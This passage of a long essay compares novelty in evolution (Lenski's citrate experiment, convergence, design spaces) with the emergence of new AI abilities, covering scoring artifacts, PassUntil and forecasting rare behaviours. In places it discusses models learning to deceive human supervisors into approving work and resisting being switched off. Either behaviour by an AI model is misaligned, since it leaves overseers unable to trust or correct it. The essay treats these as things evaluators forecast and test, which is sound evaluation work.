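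Leon and colleagues inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into 23 later strains that could not use citrate, and their results complicate this account. The benefit did not grow over time, as it should have if potentiation were a steady accumulation of helpful mutations. The gene raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, which was close to the smallest difference they could measure, and raised fitness by a little over 2% in the lineage where citrate use evolved. It was harmful in roughly half of the 23 strains, and in five of them it reduced fitness by more than 20%. One of those five carried the acetate mutation and had benefited from it, so that mutation cannot have been sufficient preparation on its own.

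They attribute the long wait to competition. Early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave much larger gains, and cells with those mutations would have outcompeted a cell with a 1% advantage before it could acquire the *dctA* mutation. Some of those improvements then made citrate use harmful. The trait could become established only after few large improvements remained and later mutations had removed the harm. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) accepts both the acetate and the competition explanations, but describes access to citrate as harmful before the acetate adaptation. Researchers have therefore not fully settled whether citrate use would have helped or harmed the ancestor.

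### The same trait within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the trait was not rare. They grew *E. coli* either on citrate alone or on citrate with enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, and they transferred the cultures with added food weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first growth on citrate took as few as 12 generations, and refinement took at most 100. Six of the mutants came from Lenski's ancestral strain, and all six appeared after 63 days.

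The four mutants that Van Hofwegen and colleagues sequenced had the same kinds of changes as Lenski's, including extra copies of *citT* and *dctA* and a promoter taken from another gene. Strains without *citT* never produced a citrate user. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of the trait in Lenski's flasks was "an artifact of the experimental conditions" and that no new gene function had evolved. Barry Hall had already seen *E. coli* evolve to use citrate in 1982. He was trying to evolve bacteria that could eat a different substance, and after 14 days he found them growing on the citrate in the liquid.

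The 60-hour delay probably accounts for much of the difference. When cells are transferred every day, a weak citrate user has almost no time to benefit and has to compete for glucose in every new flask. Weekly transfers give it several days in which citrate is the only plentiful food left. Leon and colleagues' findings about competition also answer the substance of the objection, because they explain why a mutation available from the start could fail under Lenski's conditions.

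Differences between strains explain less. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) points out that *E. coli* K-12 can activate *dctA* without a mutation, while Lenski's strain cannot. Most of the mutants that Van Hofwegen and colleagues list came from K-12, but the six from Lenski's strain also appeared within weeks.

The objection refutes the idea that citrate use inherently takes tens of thousands of generations to evolve. It is weaker against the claim that history mattered in Lenski's experiment, because the replays compared early and late cells, and the late cells evolved citrate use more often. The disagreement about new gene functions is mostly about whether to judge novelty by the genes or by what the organism can do. Both groups agree that the bacteria used an existing transporter and that Lenski's population acquired an ability its ancestors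 lacked.

### What biologists can predict

Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the history of life would turn out differently if it were replayed from an early point, and that each outcome is "contingent, upon everything that came before". *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021), which quotes this passage, gives a possible genetic reason. Some mutations help only in cells that already carry certain others, so the order of mutations matters and later steps depend on earlier ones.

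Jablonski distinguishes two meanings of contingency, which the citrate experiment separates. Contingency as chance means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, as it did in the twelve flasks. Contingency as history means that different starting points lead to different outcomes even under the same pressures, and the replays provide evidence for this.

Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, takes the opposite view, that evolution is "remarkably predictable". He points to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. Poisonous frogs in Madagascar closely resemble those of the American tropics, although they evolved separately. Conway Morris accepts that the citrate mutations in Lenski's population were fortuitous but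 calls this contingency "of only parochial relevance", because most other microorganisms can already use citrate. Some wild *E. coli* can too, using genes carried on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another.

However, convergence is weaker evidence against Gould than it looks. The flying theropods all inherited two-legged walking and feather-like coverings from their ancestors, so their starting points were not independent. Jablonski notes that lineages may converge partly because their shared history leaves them few ways to develop. Caribbean *Anolis* lizards have repeatedly evolved the same few combinations of limb shape and body size, but their skulls have converged in a different pattern, and many mainland species don't fit the island types. Repetition and dependence on history can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion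 is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) describes another *E. coli* experiment in which they did.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate predictions of what will evolve from predictions of where and when. Conway Morris's evidence supports predicting that some lineage will eventually evolve flight or the ability to use an abundant food, but it is little help in predicting which lineage will do so, or when. In 1988, a biologist who knew of Hall's accident could have predicted that *E. coli* was capable of evolving citrate use, but would have had no basis for predicting which of the twelve flasks it would happen in or that it would take 31,000 generations.

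Even the results of the experiment give only a rough forecast. One population evolved the trait after about 31,000 generations, and the other eleven went at least 70,000 generations without it, which makes one success in about 800,000 population-generations. If the rate were constant, a population without the trait would have about a 1.2% chance of evolving it in its next 10,000 generations. With only one success, the data are compatible with chances from about 0.03% to 7%. The replays also show that the rate is not constant, since clones from the successful branch produced citrate users about eight times as often as clones from the other two branches.

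Knowing a cell's branch would therefore have improved the forecast considerably. But the potentiating mutations had no known effect that the researchers could screen for, so they could identify a potentiated clone only by letting it evolve again and seeing whether citrate users appeared.

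## How novelty in engineered systems differs from novelty in evolution

Engineers work towards a purpose and natural selection does not, but *Spaces of the possible* (Wagner and Rosen, 2014) reviews nine features that innovation in technology and in evolution share. Trial and error drives both. Useful information passes between lineages, as genes among bacteria and as ideas among engineers. Similar innovations arise independently several times, and bursts of change alternate with long periods of stability. Wagner and Rosen explain these similarities by treating both kinds of innovation as a search through a space of possible designs. If they are right, some of what biologists know about such searches may also apply to AI models.

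### Searching for designs

A word puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1879 shows how such a search works. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. "Head" becomes "tail" by way of heal, teal, tell and tall. The player has to find such a path among 26^4, or 456,976, possible four-letter strings. Erwin uses the puzzle to introduce evolutionary spaces and notes that the biologist John Maynard Smith described proteins in the same way. One protein can evolve into another if a path of small changes connects them and every protein on the path works.

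RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is the best-understood case. Each of the roughly 10^60 possible RNA sequences 100 letters long has 300 neighbours, because each letter can change to any of three others. Many sequences fold into the same shape, so a lineage can accumulate mutations without changing shape until a single mutation produces a new one. Erwin compares each set of sequences with the same shape to a country. A step out of France is likely to end in Germany and unlikely to end in Monaco. A new shape can therefore be close and still be hard to reach. Someone who watched only the shape would see no sign of the change beforehand, but someone who could read the sequence and knew how sequences fold could tell when the lineage was close to a new shape.

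Natural selection explains why useful traits spread, but not how they first arise, which the biologist Hugo de Vries called "the arrival of the fittest" (quoted in Nautilus). Wagner (2012) argues that variation in traits is far from random, and that its structure makes adaptation and innovation easier.

*The virtue of innovation* (Kell and Lurie-Luke, 2015) compares product design to evolution on a landscape where each location is a design and its height is how good the design is. Small improvements lead up the nearest hill, but every hill has a top. Packaging, for example, can be made lighter, but it can't weigh nothing. Reaching a higher hill requires passing through worse designs or jumping past them. Kell and Lurie-Luke compare small improvements to mutation and disruptive inventions to recombination, because most inventions combine principles that engineers already knew.

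Recombination sometimes makes innovation predictable. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) measured how many designs people can make as they acquire more components, using data from language, cooking and technology. It found that a component can start out less useful than another and later overtake it. Suppose butter appears in 10 recipes that each need one other ingredient, and saffron in 100 recipes that each need four others. A cook who has 20% of the other ingredients can make about two of the butter recipes and probably none of the saffron ones (100 × 0.2^4 = 0.16). With 90% of the ingredients, the cook can make about 9 dishes with butter and 66 with saffron. Anyone with the recipe book could have predicted saffron's sudden usefulness, though it looks like luck to someone who only counts finished dishes.

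### Spaces that change

Evolution has no recipe book, and Erwin doubts that biologists could write one. He thinks search describes RNA evolution well but leaves out three ways evolution changes the space being searched. The space can gain dimensions, as when a genome gets longer. Lineages can acquire new ways of moving through it, such as taking genes from other species. Evolution can also create an entirely new space, in which organisms combine features in ways rarely found elsewhere.

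The origin of animals involved all of these. Animal genomes are about twice as large as those of their ancestors, and many animal proteins contain new segments or new arrangements of old ones. Animals also evolved new kinds of circuits for controlling genes. As a result, trilobites and sea lilies developed in very different ways despite sharing many genes. Even a complete list of possible single-celled organisms would not have included animals like these.

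AI developers change their spaces too. They add parameters, or train a text model on images. Introducing reinforcement learning gave them a new way to move through the space of parameters. A new harness can also make new behaviours possible. However, developers make these changes deliberately and know when they made them, whereas palaeontologists have to infer such changes from what came later. A forecaster can therefore know when old trends are least reliable, even without knowing what the new space contains. In *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, a Nautilus interview about his latest book, Erwin says that AI does seem to be creating spaces that nobody could anticipate, but that he doesn't understand it well enough to be sure.

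Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make a more radical claim in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. They argue that nobody can state the space of evolutionary possibilities in advance. A physicist who wants to predict a planet's path first chooses the relevant quantities, such as position and momentum. Every possible state is a combination of values of those quantities, and the laws of motion determine the planet's path through those states. In evolution, the relevant quantities keep changing. A heart helps an animal survive by pumping blood, and its sound is a side effect. But if a side effect becomes useful in new surroundings, selection starts to act on something that no biologist would have thought to measure. Longo and colleagues argue that the possible uses of a part are indefinite and have no natural order, so no procedure could list them. They conclude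 that no law determines the course of evolution. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014) extend the argument to economies in *Economics for a creative world*.

There are about 10^260 possible proteins with 200 amino acids, and the universe has had time to make only a minute fraction of them, so history determines which ones exist. Longo and colleagues admit that this is not enough to support their conclusion, because cooling glass also settles into one of a huge number of states, and physicists can describe all of those in advance. Their conclusion therefore depends on the claim that no one can list every use of a biological trait in advance. That claim is less damaging to forecasting than it sounds, because some uses can still be anticipated, such as flight for feathers. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes. Forecasters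 of AI abilities only need a list that includes the dangerous ones, many of which are things that people can already do.

The whole space of possible outputs is easy to state for a language model, since it consists of all strings of tokens up to some maximum length. But this description is as little use as the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story, which contains every possible book in no order. Erwin objects to using the library as a model of evolution because natural selection could not navigate it. An evaluator would have the same problem, since the strings include every working cyberattack but nothing marks which strings those are.

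### New relative to what

Whether something new lies inside or outside a space also depends on how the observer described the space. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, builds on work by Banzhaf and colleagues, in which an observer describes a system with a model, and a "meta-model" describes the concepts from which the observer can build models. Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty, which he illustrates with simulated creatures that evolve inside a computer:

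- Exploratory novelty fits the existing model, as when a creature has limbs of a new length.
- Expansive novelty requires a new model but no new concepts. Creatures that could only slither begin to walk, and the observer already had the concept of moving forwards over land.
- Transformational novelty requires a new concept, as when creatures that had only moved over land begin to fly.

An observer who had thought of flight beforehand would not call the flying creatures transformational. Banzhaf and colleagues update the observer's model after each surprise, so a second novelty of the same kind no longer counts as a surprise. Taylor instead judges every novelty by the original model, because each transformation opens up new possibilities, whether or not it is the first of its kind. His version is better for scoring forecasts, since evaluators who revised their categories after the event could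 make any forecasting record look good.

A set of evaluations is a model in this sense. If an AI system scores higher on an existing test, the novelty is exploratory. If it breaks into networks by a new method, and the evaluators already had the concept of breaking into networks, the novelty is expansive. If it behaves in a way for which they had no concept, the novelty is transformational. The argument against prediction starts from the premise that evaluations score only specified behaviours, and that premise is strongest for transformational novelty. But evaluators can reduce such novelty by thinking of more kinds of behaviour in advance.

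### Evolved, designed and trained

Most comparisons of biology with technology have conventional machines in mind. Trained neural networks resemble machines in some respects and organisms in others.

| | Biological evolution | Conventional engineering | Trained neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation, and recombination | Deliberate changes, with some trial and error | Calculated adjustments from a random start |
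| Must every intermediate work? | Yes, well enough to reproduce | No, prototypes can fail | No, but each adjustment usually has to reduce the error |
| What selects | Survival and reproduction | Specifications, tests and customers | Training loss or reward, then developers and customers |
| Copying between lineages | Common in bacteria, rare in animals | Easy, even from abandoned designs | Easy for whole models and methods, hard for one ability |
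| Rerunning history | Possible with frozen laboratory samples | Possible for manufacturing, not for the market | Possible with a new seed, but costly for large models |
| Spread of a new trait | Days in bacteria to millions of years | Often years or decades | As fast as developers release the model |

Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism, while engineers usually make changes on purpose, as *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* observes. But the contrast is not complete, since the same review encourages engineers to try algorithms that imitate mutation and selection, because they are good at solving design problems. In a talk summarised in *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the psychologist Ed Wasserman argues that new and creative behaviour can arise without foresight. Still, people can respond to a need, and *The fundamentals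 of cultural adaptation* suggests that inventions made in response to a new problem may be more useful, on average, than existing ones, although the older ones have a head start because more people know them.

Training changes a network by calculation rather than random mutation, but without foresight. After each batch of text, the program calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the parameters at once in the directions that lower it. In a network with a billion parameters, a random step of the same length would typically have about 1/32,000 of the effect (one divided by the square root of a billion), and half the time it would increase the error. But the calculation covers only the immediate effect, so the program cannot plan ahead like an engineer, who might accept a worse design today because it will allow a better one next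 year.

Every ancestor of a living organism worked well enough to reproduce, whereas a half-trained network can produce gibberish and still become a good model. Training still limits which abilities a network can acquire. If an internal procedure reduces the network's error only when it is complete, training does not favor building the first half. The procedure has to arise by accident or from parts that the network developed for other purposes, much as feathers evolved before flight.

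Copying between lineages makes it harder to forecast a model's abilities from its own predecessors. *Promiscuous Inventions* (2019) notes that bacteria and human cultures both borrow so much across lineages that family trees are of limited use for studying them. Engineers can also reuse traits from abandoned designs. Collins, in *The evolution of cornets*, quotes an account of research by Niles Eldredge, who found that technologies often recover such "lost" traits. AI developers can copy an entire network exactly, adopt a rival's published training method, or train one model on the outputs of another. So a company's next model may acquire an ability from a competitor's work that tests of the company's earlier models would not have revealed. But developers cannot easily transfer one ability by itself, because they seldom know which parameters produce it.

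New abilities can also spread much faster in AI. Erwin points out in the Nautilus interview that a patented invention may not make money for 10, 50 or 100 years. But a developer can release a new model to millions of people in a day, which leaves little time to prepare between an ability's first appearance and its widespread use. Some delays remain because people may not immediately discover what a model can do. Wagner (2017) describes a similar situation in biology. When organisms have many latent traits, which are useless until conditions change, the environment can limit the pace of adaptation more than mutation does. For an AI model, the corresponding limit is the prompts and tools people have tried.

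### Nobody writes the mechanism

Richard Dawkins saw no mystery in how telescopes came to exist, since people made them for a purpose. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts that he thought the real puzzle was how living organisms arose without a designer. A language model resembles both a telescope and an organism. People design the training program, but the program sets the parameters, and no one decides how the finished network will add two numbers. A telescope's drawings show how it focuses, but researchers who want to know how a network adds have to disable parts of it and see what changes, much as geneticists disable genes.

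Like organisms, networks can produce the same behaviour in many different ways. Erwin cites wrasses, a family of fish whose differently shaped jaws can work equally well. In a simple network, if you swap two neurons in the same layer along with all their connections, the list of parameters changes but the outputs do not. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Because networks that behave identically can have completely different lists of parameters, the distance between two lists is a poor guide to how close a model is to a new ability, just as the number of mutations between two RNA sequences is a poor guide to how easily one shape gives rise to another.

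### What developers know

AI developers know far more about their systems than biologists know about any lineage. They know the exact formula for the training loss, have all the training text, and decide in advance how much computing power to use. They can also save complete copies of the network throughout training, whereas Lenski's group had only occasional frozen samples of its bacteria.

People can have this information without understanding it. Suppose a model's training text contains 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion English words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to finish it. A program can search the text for instructions on picking locks, but only if someone thinks to look for them. Almost any skill that helps predict text lowers the loss, so knowing the exact loss formula doesn't much narrow down which skills a model might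 learn.

The checkpoints are the most promising advantage. Erwin told Nautilus that biologists cannot identify potentiation before the novelty it makes possible. His example is distal enhancers, stretches of DNA that activate genes from far away. He said that sponges and jellyfish have them but do not use them, while flies and mammals use them all the time. A biologist studying the earliest animals would have had no reason to think these sequences mattered. AI developers also need hindsight the first time an ability appears, but they can then compare the checkpoints from before and after, identify an internal change that came before the ability, and look for the same change in the next model. This will warn them only if the ability develops in the same way in that model.

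### Steinhardt's rule

In a 2023 blog post, Jacob Steinhardt proposed a rule for predicting new abilities from the training objective, which developers know. Under this rule, an ability is likely to appear in future models if it would lower the training loss and is simple enough to learn, even if current models show little sign of it. He applied the rule to deceiving human supervisors, which can lead them to approve work that does not deserve it.

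In hindsight, the rule works for the Word in Context benchmark, which GPT-3 failed and PaLM later passed. Knowing whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution helps a model predict the next words, so the rule would have favoured the ability appearing in a larger model. One example chosen afterwards is weak evidence, but here the rule would have done better than the experts who had looked at the scores.

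Other abilities show that the rule is incomplete. Some web pages print pieces of text next to their SHA-256 hashes, which are 64-character fingerprints computed from the text. A model that could compute the hashes would have a lower loss on those pages. The program for computing them is short, but it scrambles the text in at least 64 rounds, each depending on the one before, and a mistake in an early round makes the whole answer wrong. A network that had learned half of the rounds would do no better than guessing, so training would not reward it for getting halfway. "Simple enough to learn" must therefore mean that partial versions of the ability also lower the loss. Maynard Smith's proteins had to meet a similar condition, since every protein on the path had to work. Researchers often cannot tell whether an ability meets this condition until a model has learned it, which makes the rule hard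 to refute.

The rule also doesn't predict when a capability will appear, and neither does the loss curve. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one in every million tokens, and a model gives each correct answer a probability of one in a thousand. Its loss on those tokens is about 6.9. If it learned to add perfectly, its average loss over all text would fall by 0.0000069, which is too little for any developer to notice.

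An evaluator who relied on the rule alone would probably miss few abilities but would issue a huge number of warnings. Because the warnings would have no dates, nobody could ever show that one was false. The rule is more useful for choosing which failed tests to repeat. If a model scores zero on an ability that training would reward even in partial form, evaluators have good reason to test its successors for it. This also weakens the argument against prediction, because the training objective provides information that repeated scores of zero do not.

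### What carries over from biology

Steinhardt's rule, like Conway Morris's view of convergence, is much more useful for predicting what will eventually appear than when it will appear. Convergence also suggests that once one company's model has an ability, similar models at other companies will probably acquire it. The objection to Conway Morris was that converging lineages often share much of their history. Language models likewise share designs and much of their training text, so convergence among them is weak evidence about other kinds of AI. But this shared history makes forecasts about other language models more reliable.

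The long waits in evolution are a poor guide to how long new AI abilities take to appear. One explanation for the delay in the citrate experiment is that cells with a small advantage lost out to cells with larger ones. In a neural network, each training step combines adjustments that help with many different tasks, so small improvements can happen alongside larger ones, though tasks can still interfere when they depend on the same parameters. Developers can also add more examples of a rare skill to the training data. *E. coli* evolved citrate use within weeks when researchers changed the feeding schedule, and a change in training data could shorten the wait for an AI ability by as much.

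Animals avoid danger because ancestors that avoided it left more offspring. Language models are instead trained to predict text, and later to win approval or complete tasks, so the survival drive of animals is not evidence that models want to survive. A forecaster who expects models to resist being switched off needs another reason. For example, models might learn this behaviour from human writing, or staying on might help them complete the tasks that training rewards. Evaluators can investigate both possibilities by changing the training data or rewards for small models and observing how the models behave.

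## Sudden jumps, coarse scores and rare successes

A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 such problems, just like a model that can't solve them at all. The argument against prediction assumes that earlier models score zero on any truly new behaviour. If many of those models actually have small but growing success rates, evaluators could predict some new abilities just by measuring more finely.

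### The jumps in BIG-bench

Much of the evidence for sudden jumps comes from BIG-bench, which *Beyond the Imitation Game* introduced in 2022. The benchmark has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Scores rose steadily with model size on most tasks, but on others they stayed near zero and then shot up. The standard example became the arithmetic task, which mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores on it jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and at 68 billion for LaMDA models. Wei and colleagues report that in both families, scores stayed flat across several orders of magnitude of training computation before the jump.

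BIG-bench measured suddenness with a score called breakthroughness, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula. It divides the difference between the worst and best scores by the typical step from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). Five models that score 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 40% gain 39 points with a typical step of one point, so their breakthroughness is 39. Five models that score 1%, 11%, 21%, 31% and 41% have a breakthroughness of only 4. A flat start raises breakthroughness, and a test too coarse to register small improvements will produce a flat start whether or not the models are improving.

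Wei and colleagues instead sorted the tasks by hand, because any fixed rule for "near random" would have been arbitrary too. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks jumped relatively rarely, although the most famous example is one of them. An evaluator therefore could not have used a task's subject to guess whether it would jump next.

### How scoring can create a jump

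Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring often produces the jump. As the loss falls smoothly, the probability p that a model gets the next token right rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only when the entire answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

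| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. The chance of a perfect answer is still below 3% when p reaches 0.7, and then climbs steeply. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

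The same calculation makes the GPT-3 results on three-digit addition look much less strange. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of the three models' scores (1%, 8% and 80%) give an accuracy per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. With each doubling of model size, accuracy on whole sums rose by about 6 points at first and then by about 19, while accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points and then by about 13, a slight slowdown.

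Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens in an answer are not independent. A forgotten carry, for example, can make more than one digit wrong. They assume independence anyway because it reproduces the shape of the published jumps fairly well.

Scoring can also hide progress on multiple-choice questions, even though they have no long answers. Suppose a question has two options, and four successive models give the right one a probability of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. If the test counts only each model's preferred option, the first three models fail and the fourth succeeds. The Brier score, for which lower is better, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. If many questions cross 0.50 at about the same model size, average accuracy will jump too.

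### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored only perfect answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. The jump disappeared when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model sometimes got whole answers right, more often than guessing would, so the premise about zeros was false on these tasks. However, they tested only four models, and the largest was about 26 times the size of the next largest, so a sharp change between those two would have been hard to see on any measure.

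Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at which scoring methods produced jumps in BIG-bench. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two methods: exact match, and giving credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model's preferred option is correct. This suggests that the scoring method matters, because BIG-bench often applies several methods to the same task rather than using those two for nearly everything. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps with the Brier score, those jumps disappeared too. Some of the original jumps may also have been luck, since about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance.

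Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained one set of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only reconstructions whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This proves that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in the literature.

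### What the explanation leaves open

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they claim that some reported abilities seem to be mirages and say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

One common reply is that the exact answer is often what matters. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei makes this point about arithmetic, and it applies at least as well to a cyberattack, which either gets into the network or doesn't. In such cases the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. A forecaster can still predict the jump by extrapolating the accuracy per token and converting it into a forecast for whole answers,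 but the conversion magnifies errors. If an answer has 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 98% gives a perfect answer 13% of the time, and 99% gives one 37% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the per-token forecast therefore changes the forecast for whole answers by a factor of nearly three.

A more serious problem is that researchers found the smooth measures after the jumps had happened. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in the sense that the paper doesn't explain when, or on which measures, abrupt improvements will appear. Evaluators can give partial credit for a sum by counting correct digits. It is much less obvious how to give partial credit for finding a flaw in a program, since there may be many right answers and a wrong one may share most of its words with a right one. Wei still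 holds in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that emergence is hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. To forecast an ability, evaluators need to choose in advance a measure that improves smoothly in weak models and also tracks the ability in strong ones.

Wei and colleagues had already found that a smooth measure can mislead. On all six BIG-bench tasks they examined where LaMDA's scores had jumped, the loss on the correct answers was improving while the scores were still flat. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the incorrect answers was improving too, because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities to any answer. The two curves separated only at around the model size where the scores jumped. A forecaster who extended the early curve for correct answers on these tasks would have been extrapolating a real improvement, but not an improvement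 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

They also found that performance on three tasks with written answers jumped under every scoring method BIG-bench offered, including some that give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. I think this is weaker evidence than it looks, because simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that two of the most common overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly.

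At least for arithmetic, the zeros came from the test, but some jumps seem to remain when the scoring changes. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that models still improve in jumps on some continuous measures, and Berti and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey. These jumps may occur because a new internal circuit forms during training.

### What a zero rules out

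When a model scores zero, an evaluator can learn more by changing the scoring method, or by keeping the strict score and making many more attempts. Suppose the model fails all n independent attempts. If its true success rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3/n. The upper bound is about 14% after 20 failures (3/n gives 15%, because the approximation is slightly high for small n), 1% after 300 failures, and one in 10,000 after 30,000 failures.

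A model that gets each of ten tokens right half the time produces a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 problems, it will score zero about 91% of the time. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For this model, that is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The same model could therefore be recorded as lacking the ability or as occasionally showing it, depending on how many attempts the evaluator can run.

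More attempts help only if a right answer is hard to guess. On a question with four options, random guessing produces at least one right answer in ten attempts 94% of the time, so one right answer is no evidence that a model has the capability. Evaluators also need a quick way to check each attempt. A program can check a million sums, but a 20-hour simulated cyberattack takes too long to run a million times.

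### PassUntil

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a forecasting method based on repeated attempts. The evaluator samples answers to a question until a set number, r, have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to one or two and usually gave up after 100,000 attempts. This let them measure success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

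To forecast a larger model, they assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives a success rate of about exp(−cN^−α), where c and α are constants that the evaluator estimates from smaller models. The negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same proportion every time the model grows by the same factor. If it halves with each tenfold increase in size, and one model succeeds 0.001% of the time, the next three models, each ten times larger than the last, would succeed 0.3%, 5.6% and 24% of the time. A test with 100 problems would probably show no successes for the first two models and then an apparent breakthrough, even though the same formula describes all four.

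Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, fitted the formula to those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion before training it. On HumanEval, the set of Python problems that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 forecast, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for one series, and the model achieved 5.990%. No one should expect the method to be this accurate in general. They fitted each problem separately and used the loss on reference solutions to help with the hardest ones. A simpler fit to the average success rate predicted 6.55%. In the other series, the more detailed method predicted 4.40% and the model achieved 4.28%.

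The most relevant test for new abilities was Emoji Movie, which asks the model to name a film from a string of emojis. Wei and colleagues had listed it among the tasks that jumped with PaLM. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles were common words, since a model could guess those by luck. They predicted a success rate of 0.31%, and the actual rate was 0.26%. They had found a usable trend even though a model that succeeds 0.26% of the time would usually score zero on an ordinary test of 100 problems. However, they forecast one very low success rate from several even lower ones, and did not follow the trend up to the point where the ability becomes useful. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

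The formula failed on other tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must learn an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. Wei and colleagues had classified this group of tasks as improving smoothly, so a curve that looks smooth on an ordinary test can still rise faster than forecast. On the remaining three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

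Sudden jumps are often explained by the model having to get several steps right, but this can explain only why performance starts flat, not why it then accelerates. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows their formula, the combined task will improve more slowly than the formula predicts as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits performance. They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. This explanation fits the curves well, but they fitted it to existing results and did not use it to forecast anything.

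### Rare behaviours at deployment scale

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in the test can still occur many times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to predict such behaviours from small samples.

They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it will contain the behaviour. An evaluator can measure this probability even when it is so low, say one in a million, that the behaviour almost certainly won't appear in a test. If the behaviour is a specific response, the evaluator can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Otherwise, the evaluator has to sample many responses.

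Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores will follow a simple pattern. If s(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

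ln(1/n) = a·s(n) + b, or equivalently s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

where a and b are constants and a is negative. They estimate both constants from the ten highest scores in the sample, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

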